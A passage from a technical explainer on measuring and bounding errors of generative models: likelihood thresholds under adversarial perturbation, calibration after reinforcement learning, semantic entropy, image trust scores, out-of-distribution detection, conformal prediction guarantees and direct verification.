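Inside the ball, a point belongs to class 0 with probability 0.001/(0.001 + 0.00001), or 99%, but the model gives class 1 a probability of 99.95%. An attacker can take any class 0 point in the shell, where such points make up almost half of the data. The model classifies the point correctly, but a move of at most about 0.1 towards the centre puts it in the ball, where the model is confidently wrong. The model's density in the ball is about 1,900 times as high as in the shell, and higher than anywhere else outside the ball. Any density threshold that rejects the altered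 point would therefore also reject all the data outside the ball.

The example shows that a small divergence, even in both directions, doesn't guarantee that a likelihood threshold will catch small deliberate changes. Requiring a smaller divergence doesn't restore the guarantee if the dimension can grow. Only 73 more dimensions are enough to divide both divergences by 1,000 while keeping the same mistake, and a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

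The example doesn't show that trained networks contain such a ball, since Fetaya and colleagues chose the data and the model by hand. They also leave open whether the weakness lies in the model or in the shape of the data. A guarantee might still be possible under further assumptions, such as a limit on how abruptly the model's class probabilities change. The example also requires an attacker, since a random change of length 0.1 would practically never move a point into the ball. Almost every direction in 200 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the centre.

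### The probability of a wording

A language model assigns an exact probability to each text, but this is the probability of one wording. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia as follows.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 |

The most likely wording is wrong, even though the model assigns Canberra a total probability of 0.65. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, so a careful, true explanation can be far less likely than a short, false answer.

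Even the total for a meaning reflects what people write, including common misconceptions. Further training removes some of these, as Kalai and colleagues note.

### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, since each answer is a single letter. Even on these, GPT-4's calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, according to 2023 OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

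A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a model can't distinguish between many questions with two options, and option A is right for 60% of them. If the model gives A the probability a, its average loss in pretraining is

−0.6 · ln a − 0.4 · ln(1 − a)

This is 0.78 at a = 0.8 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at a = 0.6, so pretraining favours the calibrated value. If reinforcement learning then gives 1 point for each right answer, the average reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a, which is highest at a = 1. The penalty β for moving away from the earlier model limits the change, but with β = 0.1 the odds of A still rise from 1.5 to 1.5 · e², or about 11, a probability of 92%. The model is still right only 60% of the time when it answers A.

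Probabilities with this kind of miscalibration can still be useful as a warning. If training raises all probabilities to the same power, their order stays the same, so the least certain answers can still be identified. A developer who knows the power can also reverse the change. Reversing it is harder if training sharpens the probabilities more for some questions than for others.

Calibration isn't enough for a useful warning. A model that gives every answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't show which answers are wrong.

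A probability written in a model's answer can be more accurate than the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Jang and colleagues found this with GPT-4o, but their task only required repeating a probability given in the prompt, which is much easier than judging whether a claim is true.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and see how the answers divide between the groups. A language model can do the grouping. The entropy of the groups, often called semantic entropy, is

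−Σ P(m) · ln P(m)

where P(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. In the example about Australia, the entropy is 1.34 nats over the four wordings but 0.65 over the two meanings. If all four wordings had named Canberra, the entropy over meanings would be zero.

Comparing repeated answers works best when a model guesses at an arbitrary fact. If its guesses were spread evenly over 365 birthdays, three samples would all agree only once in about 133,000 attempts. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which would have been a clear warning. Kalai and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 that used inconsistent answers to related questions to detect or reduce hallucinations. They also cite evidence that a network's internal activations and its answers to questions about its own certainty help predict whether it is right.

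Checking whether samples agree gives much less warning of systematic errors. DeepSeek-V3's ten counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" were all 2 or 3, so at least five gave the same wrong number. Training that narrows the model's distribution after pretraining makes this worse. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60%, five samples will all give that answer 8% of the time. If narrowing raises the probability to 88%, all five will give it more than half of the time. As the sampling temperature approaches zero, the chance that all the samples agree approaches 100%.

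Asking different models can help if they make different mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001. But models also tend to give some of the same answers, such as *oak* in Parikh's census, so several models can agree on an answer without independent evidence for it.

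## Checking outputs and guaranteeing error rates

A check on a generated output has to test both whether it looks like real data and whether it fits the condition. Raw likelihood is often a poor guide to either.

Both questions are harder to answer when the condition is a new combination, because there are no real examples to compare the output with. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trust score that needs only the training data and a pretrained network that turns images into features.

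### Scoring realism and faithfulness

The score for one generated image takes three steps:

1. **Realism, R.** Measure how far the image's features are from the average of all real training images. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where real images vary little. Then subtract the average distance for real images and divide by its standard deviation.
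2. **Faithfulness, F.** For each requested attribute, such as glasses, average the features of the real images that have each value of it. Subtract the distance to the nearest competing average from the distance to the requested one. The result is negative if the image is closer to what the user asked for. Standardise it against real images with the requested value, and average over the attributes.
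3. **Trust, T = R + F.** Lower is better. Reject the image if T is above the level that 95% of real images stay below.

Suppose an image's distance from the overall average is 1,150, and real images average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. Then R = (1,150 − 1,000)/100 = 1.5. Suppose the image's distance is 12 from "glasses" and 20 from "no glasses", a difference of −8. If that difference averages −13 with a standard deviation of 4 for real photographs of people with glasses, then F = (−8 + 13)/4 = 1.25. The image is closer to "glasses" than to "no glasses", but by a smaller margin than most such photographs. Adding R and F gives T = 2.75.

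Averaging can hide a mistake. If an image is four standard deviations off on one of four requested attributes and typical on the rest, F is only 1. A very typical image can also have a negative R that offsets a poor F.

Demirel and colleagues prove that no score computed from the observed data alone can certify that an output matches the true distribution for a combination missing from that data. For example, if drug A keeps drug B out of the cell, a generated image that shows both drugs' effects could get an excellent score and still be wrong.

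Comparing one attribute at a time requires less data. One reference combination and every combination that differs from it in a single attribute are enough. For four yes-or-no attributes, that is 5 of the 16 combinations. If the data contain only examples with none of the attributes and examples with all four, nobody can tell which attribute caused which change.

### Tests on faces and cells

The face test used this design, with the attributes male, smiling, blond hair and glasses. The other test used microscope images of four cell types under treatments that silence particular genes, with 25 combinations seen in training and 25 unseen. Demirel and colleagues measured quality with the kernel inception distance, which compares the features of generated and real images much as the Fréchet distance does. They used the real images of unseen combinations only for this evaluation. The table gives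 the range over three diffusion models.

| | Faces | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images accepted | 55–59% | 4–6% |
| Improvement in distance over a random selection | 39–44% | 39–42% |
| Rank correlation of score and distance across conditions | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |

The filter rejected about 95% of the generated cell images. Combinations missing from the training data explain only part of this, since the filter also rejected around 80% of images from models trained on all the combinations.

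For two of the three models, the trust score and the quality measure used the same feature network, which could inflate the agreement. But the third model used a different network for the score and improved just as much. Demirel and colleagues also measured the shapes and textures of the cells with CellProfiler, a standard biology program. Images for unseen combinations were further from the real average than real images usually are, and selection removed 18% to 29% of this excess distance. They write that the confidence intervals exclude zero in all six comparisons, but one interval in their table runs from −1.21 to +0.03.

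The score is better at finding bad images than at finding especially good ones. Classifiers trained on the best-scoring tenth of the cell images recognised the cell type in about 90% of real images, compared with 89% for those trained on random tenths and 80% to 84% for those trained on the worst-scoring tenth.

The score's reliability depends heavily on the feature network. With OpenPhenom, a network built for microscopy, the score tended to rank the conditions in the wrong order (a correlation of −0.54 with quality measured by another network). Nearly all the variation within a class lay in about 4 of the network's 2,304 dimensions, so the Mahalanobis distance magnified noise in the others. Even with better networks, the comparison was reliable for cell types but fragile for treatments, many of which look alike. Filtering can also reduce variety, because rare but realistic outputs score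 worse when they lie far from the average.

The score can save computation if a small extra network estimates the features from the diffusion model's internal state. On faces, rejecting images after 83 of 250 steps still improved the distance by 33%.

### Declining to answer

A similar distance can determine when a language model should not answer. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied models that summarise or translate. A model they fine-tuned on BBC articles sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

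The model's perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to its output, did not work as a warning. It was lower on average for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* than for BBC articles. Ren and colleagues instead averaged the network's final-layer vectors over the input or the output. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the training data and subtracted its distance to general web text. The table gives the AUROC for each measure.

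| Task and unfamiliar data | Perplexity | Input vectors | Output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Summaries: 38 news publishers | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Summaries: chat dialogues | 0.85 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Translation: medical texts | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Translation: computing texts | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Translation: legal texts | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

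The method failed on legal texts, which share more of their words with the training data than any of the other test sets.

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a bad output, so refusing every unfamiliar article would discard good summaries. In selective generation, the system ranks outputs by expected quality and abstains on the worst. Ren and colleagues report that perplexity ranks quality reasonably well on familiar inputs, but that combining it with the distance works much better on unfamiliar ones. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) found that light methods of this kind often detect unfamiliar inputs better than deep ensembles, which need several networks.

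Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones, and 2% of all inputs are unfamiliar. It would flag 18 unfamiliar and 98 familiar inputs out of 1,000, so about five in six flags would be false.

### Turning a score into a guarantee

A ranking doesn't tell the user how often the accepted outputs are wrong. Conformal prediction uses a score to build a set of candidates that contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate. The common version, which *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) applies to language models, sets aside n examples with known answers that played no part in training. For an error target α, it works as follows:

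1. Score the right answer to each held-out example, with a higher score if the model finds the answer less plausible.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new case, return every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 100 examples and an error target of 10%, the position is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score.

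The guarantee assumes the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning every ordering of the 101 cases is equally likely. The score of the new right answer is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 101 (ignoring ties). The set contains that answer if the rank is 91 or lower, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest score as the cutoff would give only 89.1%.

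This argument holds even for a poor model, which gets the same guarantee but larger sets. Stricter targets require more examples. With 100 examples and an error target of 0.5%, the formula requires the 101st score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set contains every candidate. A smaller set requires at least 199 examples.

The 90% is also an average over possible held-out samples. The true coverage for a single sample typically differs from that average by about 3 percentage points with 100 examples and about half a point with 4,000.

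### Sets of words and sentences

Nobody can score every possible text, so one option is to build a set of possible next tokens at each step, but these sets can be enormous. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) tests such sets by feeding the model a reference text and checking whether each set contains the actual next token. Ordinary nucleus sampling achieved its coverage mostly through sets of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens, and the conformal version was even more extreme. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) points out that coverage can't be measured this way when the model writes freely.

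When each step has its own guarantee, the guarantee for the whole text also weakens as the text gets longer. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (2023) proves that if each of L steps has coverage of at least 1 − α, the whole sequence has coverage of at least (1 − α)^L. For 20 steps at 90% each, this lower bound is about 12%. Guaranteeing 90% for the whole 20-step sequence would require about 99.5% at each step. *CoVeR* (2025) adds that a good but unusual answer may drop out early because its first few tokens score badly.

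Another option is to generate a few complete sequences and calibrate on those. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* used beam search, which keeps the most promising partial sequences at each step. With five sequences, the right answer was among them 96% of the time for sums such as 1789 + 111, but only 64% of the time for the products of chemical reactions. So for the reactions, no threshold for selecting from those five can include the right answer 90% of the time.

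In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) let the number of samples vary. Their method draws responses, removes poor ones and stops when a calibrated rule indicates that the set is sufficient. This guarantees that the set contains at least one acceptable response at the chosen rate. They report reaching many target levels with a limited number of samples in question answering, summarisation and radiology reports.

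If each response has an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples will include at least one acceptable response with probability 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92, which is enough for 90% coverage. But on average about five of the seven will be unacceptable, and the guarantee doesn't identify them. Some prompts may also never produce an acceptable response. If that is true of 15% of prompts, no stopping rule can achieve an error rate below 15%. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore first estimates the lowest error rate possible with a given number of samples.

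Someone who wants a single answer can instead have doubtful claims removed from it. This method splits each held-out answer into claims, gives each claim a confidence score, and finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. Applying the 91st smallest of 100 such cutoffs to new answers leaves at least 90% of them free of false claims, on average.

This method can also remove true claims. If an answer has three true claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 and a false one at 0.6, any threshold that removes the false claim also removes the true one at 0.4. An empty answer contains no false claims, so deleting everything always satisfies the guarantee. An error rate for this method therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of true claims the method keeps.

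### The worst output in the set

*Conformal Reliability* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate how bad a model's output might be. The method, Conformal ReLiability, compresses the model's outputs into short codes and learns a region that should contain the code for a given condition. This region is too small at first, so the method measures how far held-out codes lie outside it and widens it by a threshold calibrated on those distances. It then searches the widened region for the code whose decoded output is least similar to the condition or to a reference answer, and uses that similarity as the reliability score.

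The coverage test used artificial data in which each output is a pair of numbers, with 4,000 examples for calibration and 4,000 for testing. The table compares the method with three others at a target coverage of 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Area of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal ReLiability | 89.2% | 233 |
| Calibration on decoded outputs | 89.4% | 235 |
| Quantile region without calibration, tuned by hand | 91.5% | 287 |
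| Conformal sets built from random samples | 90.0% | 854 |

The shortfall of 0.8 points is small enough to be due to chance. Coverage was 89.5% before decoding. A decoder that reproduces outputs perfectly can't reduce coverage, so the small drop comes from reconstruction errors, which the guarantee assumes don't occur. The main advantage over calibrating on decoded outputs is speed. With codes of 12 numbers, calibration took about a minute instead of 34 hours.

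At a target of 98%, the area of the method's sets rose from 233 to 399.

On photo captions, the reliability score changed the ranking of four models. The model with the lowest average similarity between caption and image (0.233) had the highest worst-case similarity (0.007), while the model with the highest average (0.255) had a worst case of −0.004. All four worst cases were close to zero and within 0.015 of each other, so the new ranking depends on small differences.

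The guarantee covers the model's own output, not the right answer, so a model that always wrote the same wrong caption could have perfect coverage with a tiny set. Correctness affects the guarantee only through the similarity measure. The search also runs over feature vectors, and the worst vector it finds may not correspond to any caption the model would write.

### What the 90% averages over

A 90% coverage guarantee can hold even if coverage is 95% on nine tenths of the cases and 45% on the remaining, harder tenth, because the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If the harder cases later make up half of the total, coverage falls to 70%. The guarantee no longer applies then, because the new cases aren't exchangeable with the held-out ones.

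The guarantee can also fail for cases the user selects by looking at the sets. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain a single candidate, and 90 of those candidates are wrong. Of the 400 larger sets, 10 miss the right answer. The overall error rate is 10%, but someone who acts only on the single candidates is wrong 15% of the time.

For a continuous condition, such as a sensor reading, no method can guarantee useful coverage at every value without assumptions about the data. The proof takes any condition c and any candidate y, however absurd, and compares the real distribution with one that differs only in a tiny interval around c, where the right answer is always y. If the interval has probability δ, then all n examples fall outside it with probability at least 1 − nδ, and in that case the data look the same under both distributions.

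A method with 90% coverage at every condition has to include y at c at least 90% of the time in the second world, and therefore at least 90% − nδ of the time in the real world. With 100 examples and δ at one in a million, this is 89.99%. Since δ can be as small as we like and y can be any output, every candidate must be in the set at least 90% of the time. If the number of possible outputs is unlimited, so is the average size of the set.

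We could rule out the second world by assuming that the right answers change only gradually with the condition. Altekrüger and colleagues' bound for single measurements relies on such an assumption.

A partial remedy is to calibrate each group of conditions, such as each hospital or language, separately. The guarantee then holds for every group, but only on average within it. Each group needs its own held-out examples, and at a 10% error target, the method has to return every candidate for a group with fewer than nine.

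If only the frequencies of the conditions change, weighting the held-out examples can restore the guarantee. In the example where the harder cases go from 10% to 50%, each hard example gets a weight of 5 and each easy one a weight of 5/9. This requires knowing the new frequencies, and it reduces precision, since 100 weighted examples give about as much precision as 36 unweighted ones. Weighting can't help if conditions are missing from the held-out data or if the right answers themselves have changed.

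*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* gives more weight to the held-out cases most similar to the new one. Gao and colleagues also cite methods that adjust the scores to make coverage more even across conditions. These methods can improve coverage under the worst conditions but do not guarantee 90% for each condition.

### Checking against something outside the model

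All of these methods rely on examples that resemble the new case. Some outputs can instead be checked directly.

A search can find a source for a factual claim. Reading the source rules out an invented reference and shows whether the source supports the claim. The source can still be wrong, and agreement among several websites adds no evidence if they copied the same mistake.

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tested. If it passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs users will provide, its failure rate on such inputs is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence about how it handles inputs chosen to break it. The tests also need a reliable way to recognise a correct result.

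A formal proof can cover every input. A proof checker verifies that each step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, regardless of the probability the model assigned to the proof. But the formal statement may not express what the user wanted. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement "the output is in ascending order". A specification of sorting must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

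Unlike a coverage rate, a physical measurement can test a particular case, as the extra scans in the Deep Resolve Boost study did. But measurements have their own errors, and a laboratory can test only a few of a model's outputs. Demirel and colleagues therefore suggest using their score to choose which predictions to test first.

Direct checks also make conformal sets more useful, because the checks can identify a correct member. Suppose 90% of sets of seven programs contain a correct one, and the tests catch every incorrect program. The user then gets a correct program in 90% of cases, and in the other 10% learns that all seven failed.
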